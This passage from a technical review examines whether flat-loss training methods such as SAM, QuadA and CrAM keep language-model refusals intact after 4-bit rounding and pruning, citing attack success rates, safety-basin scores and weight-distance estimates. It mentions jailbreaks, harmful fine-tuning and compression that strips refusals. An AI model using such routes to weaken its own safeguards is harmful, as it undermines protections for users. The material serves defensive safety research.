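| 12, 24, 29 and 31 (their own score) | 21 | 27 |
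| 13 to 16 (SNIP) | 21 | 34 |
| 28 to 31 (Wanda) | 21 | 41 |

The five models are almost indistinguishable before rounding, but afterwards one gives twice as many harmful answers as another. By this judge, refining the layers chosen using Liu and colleagues' score left the rounded model only as safe as no refinement, and refining those chosen using either pruning score made it less safe. Liu and colleagues conclude that their score identifies the right layers to refine, but a method that reliably flattened the safety loss shouldn't make the rounded model less safe. Repeating the refinement with different random directions, or adding equally small random changes to the weights, would show how much of this difference is due to chance.

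The way Liu and colleagues chose their settings could have made luck matter more. They list four learning rates and five values of $\beta$ for refining all layers, or 20 combinations, but don't say which one produced the published model or how they chose it. If they chose it by its ASR on the test requests, the published figure is too low.

Two results suggest that the effect is real. First, refining all layers lowered the ASR at all four levels of activation noise, according to all three judges. The reductions were small, at 0.9 to 1.4 points on the HarmBench judge, but their consistency is harder to attribute to chance. Second, Liu and colleagues compared the refined model with one given ten more ordinary training steps instead. The refined model had a lower average ASR under rounding and both kinds of noise, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. But this comparison doesn't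 rule out lucky rounding, because ten ordinary steps also change which way individual weights round.

### Results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct

The results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct are less informative about rounding, because W4A16 didn't raise its ASR by the HarmBench judge. The original chat model's ASR was 29.7% before rounding and 27.7% after. Ordinary safety training reduced these figures to 11.0% and 8.7%. Refining all layers lowered the W4A16 ASR to 7.7%, and refining selected layers lowered it to 8.3%, which are three fewer harmful answers and one fewer than with ordinary training. ASR was also slightly lower after refinement by the other judges. The largest drop was by the check for refusal phrases, from 11.7% to 10.0% with all layers refined and 8.0% with selected layers refined.

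W4A4 quantization raised Qwen's perplexity from about 8 to more than 2,800 in every version, so the output was presumably gibberish. The harmfulness scores therefore can't be used to judge refusal. The check for refusal phrases counted every answer as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier counted almost none.

### How the method compares with SAM

Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with SAM, so their results can't show whether training against worst-case weight perturbations would protect refusals better or worse than training against random ones. *Downgrade to Upgrade* compared its hybrid method with SAM for unlearning. The hybrid method alternates blocks of ordinary and zeroth-order steps and ends with a zeroth-order block. On the Harry Potter data, models trained with it recovered less of the forgotten text after 4-bit GPTQ rounding than models trained with SAM.

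Zeroth-order steps alone gave weaker unlearning before rounding, but the unlearning held up unusually well afterwards, probably because these steps led to a different region of weight space. When the researchers interpolated between this model's weights and those of a model trained with Adam, performance changed, which suggests that the two models were in separate basins. Performance stayed stable when they interpolated between Adam's weights and those from simplified gradient methods.

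This suggests that zeroth-order training needs enough steps to reach a new region. The hybrid method uses as many zeroth-order steps as ordinary ones, typically in blocks of 20. Liu and colleagues used only ten zeroth-order steps at the end, which barely moved the model, so longer zeroth-order training might still protect refusals despite their weak results.

### Training with noisy activations

W4A4 also rounds activations. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of approximating only the activations, with the weights kept at full precision. With 4-bit activations from SmoothQuant, a common rounding method, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.19% to 55.19%, while perplexity rose only from 8.05 to 10.35.

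Their remedy, QuadA, adds random noise to the activations during DPO training. For each model, they first find the amount of noise that produces the highest ASR. More noise than that makes the output meaningless, so the ASR falls again. They then add this amount to the layers where noise does the most damage to safety, usually the first four or five. With $L_{\text{DPO}}^{\varepsilon}$ for the DPO loss under this noise and $f_1(x)$ for the first layer's output on a prompt $x$, the objective is

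$$L_{\text{QuadA}}(w)=L_{\text{DPO}}^{\varepsilon}(w)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\cos\big(f_1(x_i),f_1(x_j)\big)$$

The second term rewards the model for giving different prompts in the safety data similar first-layer outputs. Zhang and colleagues had found that harmful prompts form a cluster in these outputs, and that noise scatters the cluster until it overlaps with harmless prompts. QuadA lies between SAM and the average-case method because it uses a worst-case amount of noise in a random direction.

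Zhang and colleagues trained ten models on about 74,000 examples. When tested under noise, models given safety training without added noise had attack success rates of 36% to 81%, compared with 1.05% or less for models trained with QuadA. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rates were 61.84% and 0.19%.

These effects are far larger than those of zeroth-order refinement. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with 10% more noise, its ASR was 45.79%. Such a small change should hardly have mattered if training had made the loss flat over a broad region. They take this as evidence that the exact amount of noise is critical, but don't explain why.

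QuadA also protected models against jailbreaks when there was no noise. On DRA, an attack that hides the request in a word puzzle, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 75.3% originally, 58.4% after ordinary DPO and 0.2% after QuadA. The models may therefore have become more inclined to refuse in general, but Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness by perplexity, which can't detect over-refusal.

Zhang and colleagues tested QuadA with simulated noise, not with SmoothQuant or other real rounding methods, and they never rounded the weights. Tolerance to activation errors may not carry over to weight errors. If a layer multiplies its input $e$ by weights $W$, an input error $\varepsilon$ shifts the output by $\varepsilon W$, whereas a weight error $\delta$ shifts it by $e\delta$. The two studies also disagree about which layers matter in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues found that activation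 noise did most of its damage in the first five layers, but Liu and colleagues used their score to select layers 11, 12 and 19 for refinement. Their different methods could explain this. Liu and colleagues changed the weights of one layer at a time and measured the loss, while Zhang and colleagues added noise to the activations of many layers together and counted harmful answers.

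## How far rounding and pruning move the weights

A flat basin is certain to protect a model from compression only if the compressed weights lie inside it. In a model with 8 billion weights, 4-bit rounding moves the weights about 4,000 times further than a common SAM radius, and setting the half with the smallest magnitudes to zero moves them nearly 10,000 times further. SAM could still help, but not because it controls the loss within that radius. Computing the training loss at the compressed weights is more direct and has worked much better than SAM in tests of ordinary accuracy.

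### The distance in an 8-billion-weight model

Suppose the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Their overall length is then

$$\|w\|\approx0.02\times\sqrt{8\times10^9}\approx1{,}790$$

Symmetric 4-bit rounding sets its step from the largest absolute value in each group. In a group of 128 such weights, that value averages about 2.8 standard deviations, or 0.057, and dividing it by 7 gives a step of about 0.0081. If errors of every size up to half a step are equally common, their root-mean-square size is the step divided by $\sqrt{12}$, so the total distance is

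$$\|\delta_{\text{round}}\|\approx\frac{0.0081}{\sqrt{12}}\times\sqrt{8\times10^9}\approx210\approx0.12\,\|w\|$$

For pruning, half of the weights lie within 0.674 standard deviations of zero. Because they are the smallest, deleting them removes only about 7.1% of the squared length:

$$\|\delta_{\text{prune}}\|\approx\sqrt{0.071}\,\|w\|\approx0.27\,\|w\|\approx480$$

The same assumptions give distances for other changes. Bfloat16 in the table is a common 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant bits of each weight.

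| Change to the weights | Share of $\|w\|$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Common SAM radius | 0.003% | 0.05 |
| Converting from 32 bits to bfloat16 | 0.15% | 3 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.65% | 12 |
| Deleting the smallest 20% | 6.5% | 120 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 12% | 210 |
| Deleting the smallest 50% | 27% | 480 |

In real models, layers differ in scale, and unusually large weights widen the rounding step for their whole group. GPTQ also adjusts weights that it hasn't rounded yet, and Wanda deletes some weights that aren't among the smallest, so both can move the weights further than simple rounding and pruning do. Common tools leave some layers at 16 bits, which reduces the distance. These details could change the distances somewhat, but not by a factor of thousands.

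A measurement on real models supports the estimate for rounding. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, found a cosine similarity of about 0.9955 between pretrained weights and their versions in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. At that similarity, the rounded weights differ from the originals by at least 9.5% of the original vector's length, which would be a distance of 170 in the 8-billion-weight model.

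A developer can't just raise SAM's radius to 210, because a radius of 0.1 already interfered with training in the unlearning experiments by Fan and colleagues. Relative radii come closer. The 0.5% that Wu and colleagues used for image classifiers would be a distance of 9 here. The random weight changes that Liu and colleagues used can go further than rounding, with a distance of about 270 at their largest setting, 0.003. But training with random changes lowers only the average loss at that distance, so it doesn't guarantee a low loss after any particular change.

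### Where the local guarantee ends

The bypass boundary from the ShaPO work gives the distance within which the safety loss should stay below a threshold. Yang and colleagues derived it but didn't compare it with the size of a compression error. If the loss can rise by 1 before the model counts as unsafe, their curvatures for LLaMA-3-8B give these boundaries:

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Boundary, $\sqrt{2/\lambda_{\max}}$ |
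|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.2 | 0.28 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 0.37 |
| Dr.DPO | 9.5 | 0.46 |
| ShaPO-T | 6.2 | 0.57 |

The boundary doubles from the base model to ShaPO-T, but it remains far too small. ShaPO's flattening covers only the selected 1% of value vectors, which contain about 19 million weights. Rounding those weights alone to 4 bits would move them by about 10, or 18 times the boundary:

$$\frac{0.0081}{\sqrt{12}}\times\sqrt{1.9\times10^7}\approx10$$

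Training would have to lower the largest eigenvalue from 6.2 to 0.02 to extend the boundary to 10. Extending it to 210, the distance for all the weights, would require an eigenvalue of about 0.00005.

A model outside the boundary isn't necessarily unsafe, since the formula assumes that the weights move in the worst possible direction. Even conversion to bfloat16, a format in which developers routinely release models, would move the weights five times as far as ShaPO-T's boundary. But at these distances, flat training can help with compression only if the loss stays low far beyond the radius used in training, or if compression moves the weights mostly in directions where the loss doesn't rise steeply.

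Rounding errors probably do miss most of the steep directions, because there are so many other directions for them to take. Near a minimum, a random weight change $\delta$ in a model with $n$ weights raises the loss by an average of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta\right]=\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

With $\|\delta\|=210$ and 8 billion weights, a direction with ShaPO-T's largest curvature adds only about 0.00002 to the loss. The average rise in loss reaches 1 when the trace, the sum of all the curvatures, is about 360,000, which is equivalent to about 58,000 directions with the largest curvature. Yang and colleagues don't report the trace, which would be more informative about rounding than the largest curvature is.

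This argument is rough. Rounding errors depend on the weights, and pruning moves every deleted weight to zero, so neither change is random. The quadratic approximation may also fail long before a distance of 210.

The distance the weights move is a poor predictor of damage on its own. Chen, Beyer and colleagues compared pretrained models with untrained copies that had random weights. Rounding changed the weights of both by nearly the same proportion, but in Qwen3-32B the resulting error in the final layer's activity was 5.5 times larger in the untrained copy. In the pretrained model, the new error from each layer tended to partly cancel the error from earlier layers. When Chen and colleagues removed this cancellation from 32 of the 64 layers, the final error, relative to the size of the activity, nearly tripled.

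Rounding Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy across six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points, but it changed the most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions in three sets of text. The study didn't measure refusals, so it doesn't show whether the same cancellation protects them.

Ordinary training choices also affect how well a model tolerates rounding. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) analysed the training histories of open models with up to 32 billion weights. They found that quantization error depended on the learning rate and its interaction with other settings, and that it diverged from validation loss once the learning rate fell. A fair test of SAM therefore has to use the same learning-rate schedule with and without SAM, because otherwise an effect of the schedule could be mistaken for an effect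 of flatness.

### SAM and compressed language models

Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that flatness sometimes extends beyond SAM's radius, but the benefit is usually modest. In *Train Flat, Then Compress*, Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022) fine-tuned BERT with a SAM radius of 0.05. If BERT's 85 million main weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, deleting the smallest half would move the weights a distance of about 50, or 1,000 times the radius.

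Na and colleagues pruned the models by repeatedly deleting 10% of the weights, resetting the rest to their values before fine-tuning, and training again. The table gives scores on four tasks, each at a different sparsity.

| Task | Weights deleted | Adam, unpruned | SAM, unpruned | Adam, pruned | SAM, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90% | 89.1 | 89.2 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
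| Logical inference (MNLI) | 70% | 84.6 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 50% | 53.3 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 49.5 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.5 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 87.8 |

SAM clearly made the model easier to prune on the duplicate-question task, but on question answering, most of its advantage was already there before pruning. The benefit was also less consistent when Na and colleagues continued training after each round of pruning without resetting the weights. It shrank to 0.2 points on duplicate questions, and SAM did slightly worse than Adam on two of the smaller tasks.

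Part of SAM's benefit came from which weights remained after pruning. Na and colleagues took the weights kept after training with SAM and those kept after training with Adam, then retrained both sets with Adam. The sets chosen with SAM tended to do better, so SAM had changed which weights were small enough to delete. A flat basin around the final weights can't fully explain this effect, and the effect wouldn't help someone who prunes a released model without retraining it.

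Na and colleagues tested quantization at 8 bits but not at 4. Models trained with SAM scored higher after rounding, and their scores varied less between training runs. Averaging the weights from different points in training, another way to find flat regions, matched or beat SAM on several pruning tasks. The researchers declined to make strong claims about flat minima in general because they had examined only a few ways of reaching them.

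A more recent study, *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), tested 4-bit rounding on two small language models that generate text. It continued training them on web text with the standard optimizers AdamW, SGD and Muon, with and without sharpness-aware steps, then rounded them with AWQ. The table shows how much rounding raised perplexity.

| Training | nanoGPT, 124 million weights | Pythia, 70 million weights |
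|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.55% | 11.12% |
| AdamW with SAM | 3.58% | 10.46% |
| SGD | 4.46% | 14.46% |
| SGD with SAM | 4.53% | 14.56% |
| Muon | 3.98% | 10.96% |
| Muon with a variant of SAM | 3.42% | 10.20% |

The improvements on Pythia with AdamW and Muon were small but larger than the variation between training runs. On nanoGPT with Muon, the sharpness-aware model had slightly higher perplexity before rounding and both versions ended up at almost the same value, so the apparent improvement isn't a real benefit. Random perturbations didn't help Muon on either model. The choice of optimizer mattered more than whether Geetika and colleagues added sharpness-aware steps. They measured only the overall loss, so their results don't show what happens to a safety loss.

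### Training with the compression error

Developers can avoid the distance problem by using the compression error itself as the perturbation. SQuAT, from Wang and colleagues, does this for rounding. With $Q(w)$ for the rounded weights, its objective is

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L\big(Q(w)+\varepsilon\big)$$

The SAM perturbation starts from the rounded weights, so a small radius is enough to cover points around the model that people will actually run. Each step computes both of SAM's gradients starting from the rounded weights but applies the update to the unrounded weights. This method, called the straight-through estimator, is necessary because rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so an exact gradient would not show which way to change the weights.

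SQuAT also learns the size of the rounding step. Wang and colleagues found that learning the step and the weights together was unstable and often did worse than the same method without SAM, so they alternated between updating the weights and the step. In BERT models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, adding SAM to training with rounding raised scores by about half a point on average over eight tasks. The largest gain was on a paraphrase task, from 83.4% to 85.1%, and there was no gain on duplicate questions.

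CrAM (compression-aware minimization) puts the uphill step before compression. Peste, Vladu and colleagues (2022), in *CrAM*, designed it so that a developer could train one model and later prune it to different levels without retraining. With $C$ for a compression method, the objective is

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L\big(C(w+\varepsilon)\big)$$

A training step moves the weights uphill, compresses them and computes a second gradient at the result:

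$$\tilde w=C\big(w+\rho\,\nabla L(w)\big),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w)$$

Unlike SAM, CrAM doesn't rescale the first gradient to a fixed length. If five weights are 0.70, −0.32, 0.21, 0.08 and −0.03, and the uphill move is (0.01, 0.02, −0.02, 0.01, 0), then deleting the two weights smallest in magnitude after the move gives (0.71, −0.30, 0.19, 0, 0). The uphill move has length 0.03, but CrAM computes the second gradient at a point 0.09 away from the original weights, and most of that distance comes from the pruning.

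The main version, CrAM+, adds the gradient at the original weights to the update so that the uncompressed model stays accurate. This needs no extra computation because the uphill step already computes that gradient. The "multi" version also picks a random sparsity for each step. Peste and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer questions, then applied plain magnitude pruning once, without retraining. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

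| Weights deleted | Adam | SAM | CrAM+ at 50% sparsity | CrAM+ at several sparsities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| 60% | 32.5 | 33.4 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 10.1 | 25.3 | 86.8 |
| 80% | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 82.5 |

SAM barely helped, while CrAM+ preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy at the sparsities targeted in training. SAM helped more with ResNet50, an image network. After Peste and colleagues deleted 80% of its weights, accuracy was 52.0% with ordinary training, 60.2% with SAM and 75.8% with CrAM+. They corrected the network's normalization statistics after pruning, using 1,000 training images.

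They also rounded two image networks to 4 bits:

| Network and precision | Original model | SAM | CrAM+ with 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, full precision | 69.8% | 70.5% | 70.1% |
| ResNet18, 4 bits | 66.2% | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| ResNet50, full precision | 76.1% | 76.9% | 76.7% |
| ResNet50, 4 bits | 74.1% | 74.8% | 75.8% |

SAM's advantage after rounding came almost entirely from its higher starting accuracy. Rounding lowered the SAM models' accuracy by 3.4 and 2.1 points, about the same as the drops of 3.6 and 2.0 points for the original models. CrAM+ reduced the drops to 0.8 and 0.9 points.

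The uphill step seems to contribute less to this success than the compression does. Peste and colleagues removed it from CrAM+ and trained a small image network at several sparsities. With 90% of its weights deleted, the network was 90.0% accurate without the uphill step and 90.1% accurate with it. The step mattered more when they pruned the network more heavily than in training. A network trained at 50% sparsity and pruned to 90% was 56.7% accurate without the step and 71.1% accurate with it.

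*SAFE* (2025) combines flatness and pruning more closely than earlier work, applying a sharpness-aware objective while forcing the model to become sparse during training. It reports better results than its baselines on image classification and language modelling. Like CrAM, it shows that flatness and pruning can work well together when the developer controls the compression, but developers don't control how other people compress their copies of a released model.

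### What CrAM would look like for refusals

The following adaptation of CrAM+ to refusal training is a construction, not a published method, and no experiment supports it yet. Refusing everything would minimize the refusal loss on its own, so the construction adds a loss on helpful answers to harmless requests:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(w)=L_{\text{refusal}}(w)+\mu\,L_{\text{helpful}}(w)$$

Here $\mu$ sets the weight of the helpful answers. If $\mathcal C$ is a set of compression methods, such as 4-bit rounding and magnitude pruning at several sparsities, the objective is

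$$\min_w\;L_{\text{mix}}(w)+\mathbb{E}_{C\sim\mathcal C}\left[\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L_{\text{mix}}\big(C(w+\varepsilon)\big)\right]$$

Each training step would work as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the mixed loss at the current weights.
2. Choose a compression method $C$ at random and form $\tilde w=C(w+\rho g)$.
3. Compute the gradient $\tilde g$ at $\tilde w$. If $C$ is pruning, set the entries for deleted weights to zero.
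4. Update the uncompressed weights: $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(g+\tilde g)$.

This procedure could prevent the problem seen in the unlearning experiments, where rounding erased small weight changes. Ordinary refusal training may stop once the unrounded model refuses. Under the CrAM objective, the refusal loss would stay high if the rounded model didn't refuse, so training would keep changing the weights until enough of them rounded to new values for the rounded model to refuse too.

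The protection might not extend to compression methods that training left out. In the BERT experiment, training at 50% sparsity gave little protection at 70%. But BERT models trained with magnitude pruning also did well when pruned with oBERT, a more sophisticated method. For quantization, a developer could use simple rounding at every training step, but GPTQ takes minutes per run, which is too slow. An experiment would therefore have to check whether training with simple rounding also protects refusals under GPTQ, AWQ and NF4.

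Even if a model trained with CrAM kept refusing after compression, that wouldn't confirm the flatness hypothesis. The CrAM objective requires a low loss only at and near the compressed weights. The loss could still be high in other directions at the same distance from the original weights, so the model might not be in a wide flat basin.

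## Whether a flat safety loss predicts that refusal survives

If the flatness hypothesis is right, of two models that refuse equally often, the one with the flatter safety loss should refuse more often after compression. Existing measurements give this prediction little support. Two chat models with high flatness scores still became more likely to answer harmful requests after 4-bit rounding. Safety training can make refusal a hundred times flatter by one measure, yet a little harmless fine-tuning can still undo the refusal. There is much clearer evidence that general quality is a poor guide to whether a compressed model will refuse.

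### Safety basins and the VISAGE score

A simple way to measure flatness is to move the weights in a random direction and count refusals. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew a random direction $d$, rescaled it separately in each layer $l$, and moved the weights to $w+\alpha\hat d$, where

$$\hat d_l=\frac{d_l}{\|d_l\|}\,\|w_l\|$$

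With this scaling, $\alpha$ is the distance moved as a fraction of the length of each layer's weight vector. By the earlier estimates, 4-bit rounding corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.12, and deleting the smallest half of the weights to about 0.27.

Peng and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in 20 steps from −0.5 to 0.5. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and checked its answers for refusal phrases. All four models stayed about as safe as before up to some distance from the original weights, a region called the safety basin, then abruptly stopped refusing. Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on knowledge tests changed more gradually. With jailbreak prompts, small random changes to the weights often made the models safer, probably because attackers had tuned those prompts to the original weights.

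The VISAGE score summarizes the basin as an average safety margin, which is 100 minus the ASR:

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_\alpha\left[100-\text{ASR}(\alpha)\right]\quad\text{where}\quad\text{ASR}(\alpha)<100$$

Peng and colleagues average the result over three random directions. Read literally, the condition on the right drops every point where the model answers all the harmful requests. A calculation for two invented models shows why this matters. Their ASR is the same in both directions along the line:

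| Distance moved ($\alpha$, either way) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ASR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Model B, ASR | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each model has 11 points, one at the centre and five on each side. For Model A, the two points at 0.5 drop out. Of the remaining nine, seven have a margin of 100 and two have a margin of 40, so the score is 780 ÷ 9, or 86.7. For Model B, only three points remain, all with a margin of 100, so it scores 100 despite its much narrower basin. Dividing by all 11 points instead would give A 70.9 and B 27.3. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. Width matters more than depth for compression.

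The edges of the basin also include broken output. At an $\alpha$ of 0.5 in either direction, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced gibberish, which the check for refusal phrases counts as harmful. The text was fluent at smaller values. At −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but also gave instructions for creating viruses. At 0.25, it refused the harmful request but said the arithmetic problem lacked information. This is only one example of each kind of prompt, but the two models had lost different abilities at the same distance from the original.

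A flatness score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one, although the weights were identical. People who run a compressed copy may not use the system prompt the developer tested.

### What the score has predicted

Peng and colleagues compared VISAGE scores with the damage from harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, their attack success rates were 90% and 95%, and after 100 examples both were 100%. The higher-scoring model did better after ten examples, but with only two models, the rankings would match half the time by chance. Vicuna also scores 77.4 elsewhere in the paper, so the measurement varies by a few points.

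Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, used VISAGE to compare four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. One had plain LoRA training and another used Vaccine, which perturbs layer outputs. A third used SaLoRA, which keeps new learning separate from the model's existing safety features. The fourth was their own method, which repairs the model after fine-tuning with the update

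$$\Delta w=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(w)$$

Here $H_{\text{retain}}$ is the Hessian of the loss on ordinary tasks. The update makes harmful answers less likely but takes smaller steps in directions where the ordinary-task loss curves sharply. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1) and the curvatures in those two directions are 100 and 1, the step is (0.01, 1).

| Training | Harmful answers before perturbation | VISAGE | VISAGE as a share of the starting margin |
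|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 | 57% |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 | 33% |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 | 36% |
| Plain LoRA | 24.7% | 21.1 | 28% |

The last column divides the score by the margin at the original weights, which is 98.5 for the first row. This correction is rough, since answers may be scored differently in the two measurements. It puts Vaccine slightly ahead of SaLoRA, so part of the VISAGE ranking reflects how safe the models were to begin with. Curvature-aware restoration stays well ahead even though it doesn't train for flatness, so a developer can apparently widen or deepen the basin without a sharpness-aware objective.

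These comparisons concern fine-tuning and random noise, so they don't show whether a higher score means fewer harmful answers after compression. Results from separate studies allow a rough check. Peng and colleagues ranked Llama-3-8B-Instruct first and Llama-2-7B-Chat second, ahead of Mistral and Vicuna. But Liu and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding roughly doubled the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and *Q-resafe* reports that AWQ raised that of Llama-2-7B-Chat by 17 points. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that refusal survives compression. It could still predict which models lose less, but testing that would require taking high-scoring and low-scoring models with similar ASRs beforehand and rounding them in the same way.

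### Quality is a poor guide to refusal

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and look at safety only if something seems wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and precision, covering six models. The quality measures were coherence and similarity to reference texts (BERTScore and ROUGE-L). In nine combinations (five are in the table), quality improved or fell by less than two points while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points.

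| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |

Seven of the 11 models rounded with AWQ or GPTQ fell into this group. Q4_K_M, another format of roughly 4 bits, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, according to the main judge. A stricter quality threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Because quality doesn't reliably predict safety, alignment-aware quantization methods try to preserve safety as well as general quality during compression.

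Measurements of the models' internals didn't identify the dangerous cases. Rounding barely changed the direction in internal activity that earlier research had associated with refusal, even in the models that stopped refusing. Neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this didn't distinguish the models that lost their refusals. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals flagged all nine dangerous cases and a borderline tenth, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same models, and calculating it requires running the compressed model.

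Perplexity is no better. Liu and colleagues subjected the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no extra safety training, to both rounding and random weight noise:

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Benchmark accuracy | ASR, HarmBench judge | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| W4A16 rounding | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
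| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| W4A4 rounding | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

Noise at level 1.5 raised perplexity seven times as much as W4A16 rounding did, but all three judges rated the noisy model safer than the W4A16 model. At level 2, the HarmBench judge still rated the noisy model safer, with an ASR of 16.7% against 21.0%, while the other two rated it less safe. Their scores differed possibly because heavy noise produces more broken text, which the judges score differently. W4A4 rounding and noise at level 1.5 gave the same perplexity, but the ASR was 10 to 22 points higher with W4A4, which also rounds activations and reduced benchmark accuracy more.

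Noise at levels 1 and 1.5 did worse than W4A16 rounding on perplexity, but rounding did worse on ASR. The noise has no stated units, so we can't compare how far the two changes moved the weights. Even so, if damage depended only on distance, whichever change moved them further would have done worse on both measures. The direction of the change must matter too, and for this model rounding moved the weights in directions that were unusually bad for refusal.

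A flatness score based on random directions would therefore have underestimated how much rounding raises the attack success rate. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, it would have slightly overestimated the effect, because W4A16 rounding slightly lowered the model's attack success rate by the HarmBench judge, while noise at level 1 raised it from 29.7% to 31.4%.

These results separate safety from quality, but they don't show that the flatness of the safety loss predicts whether refusal survives. Showing that would require comparing models whose safety losses differ in flatness, but each of these tests applies different changes to the same model.

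### Random directions and harmful ones

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares random directions in weight space, which it calls the "most-case" landscape, with the worst direction they could find. With random noise added to every weight, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept a perfect safety score on AdvBench up to a noise level of 0.001 per weight, and averaged at least 90% at 0.003.

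Under the earlier assumptions about weight size, 4-bit rounding changes a typical weight by about 0.0023, so random noise of that size should leave most of this model's refusals intact. Chen and colleagues also state that over 90% of directions leave safety unchanged at 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with their raw scores, in which the model's coding score had already reached zero at 0.006.

The worst direction, found with gradient steps, was the one in which a change of a given length did the most damage. Moving the weights in that direction made every ability collapse at the smallest distance tested, in all three models. Fine-tuning usually fell between these extremes. Moving the weights in the direction of ten steps of harmful fine-tuning made safety collapse quickly but left knowledge, mathematics and coding largely intact, so a change in the weights can damage refusal without doing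 much harm to other abilities.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. If $p$ is the average safety score under noise of size $\sigma$ per weight, then after any further move of length $D$ the average score is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.003$, the guaranteed score falls to 50% at a distance of 0.0038. Rounding an 8-billion-weight model to 4 bits moves it about 210, or 55,000 times as far.

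The gap between random and worst directions arises because models have so many weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random move has almost no component in any small set of directions. Suppose refusal depends on eight directions in a model with 8 billion weights. A random move of length 210 would typically have a component of only 0.007 within those eight. If a rounding error of the same length had a component there equal to just 1% of its length, that component would be 2.1, about 300 times as large. Testing random directions would not reveal the effect of such an error.

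Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, give an example of such uneven sensitivity. They define the alignment direction as the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its unaligned base model. Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed safe over a wide range along this direction, but lost its refusals after much smaller moves in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They call this a "narrow safety basin". Their method, AsFT, penalizes the part of each fine-tuning update that isn't along the alignment direction:

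$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|\Delta w_\perp\|^2$$

Across fine-tuning sets with up to 20% harmful examples, the share of harmful answers averaged 4.1% with AsFT and 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.
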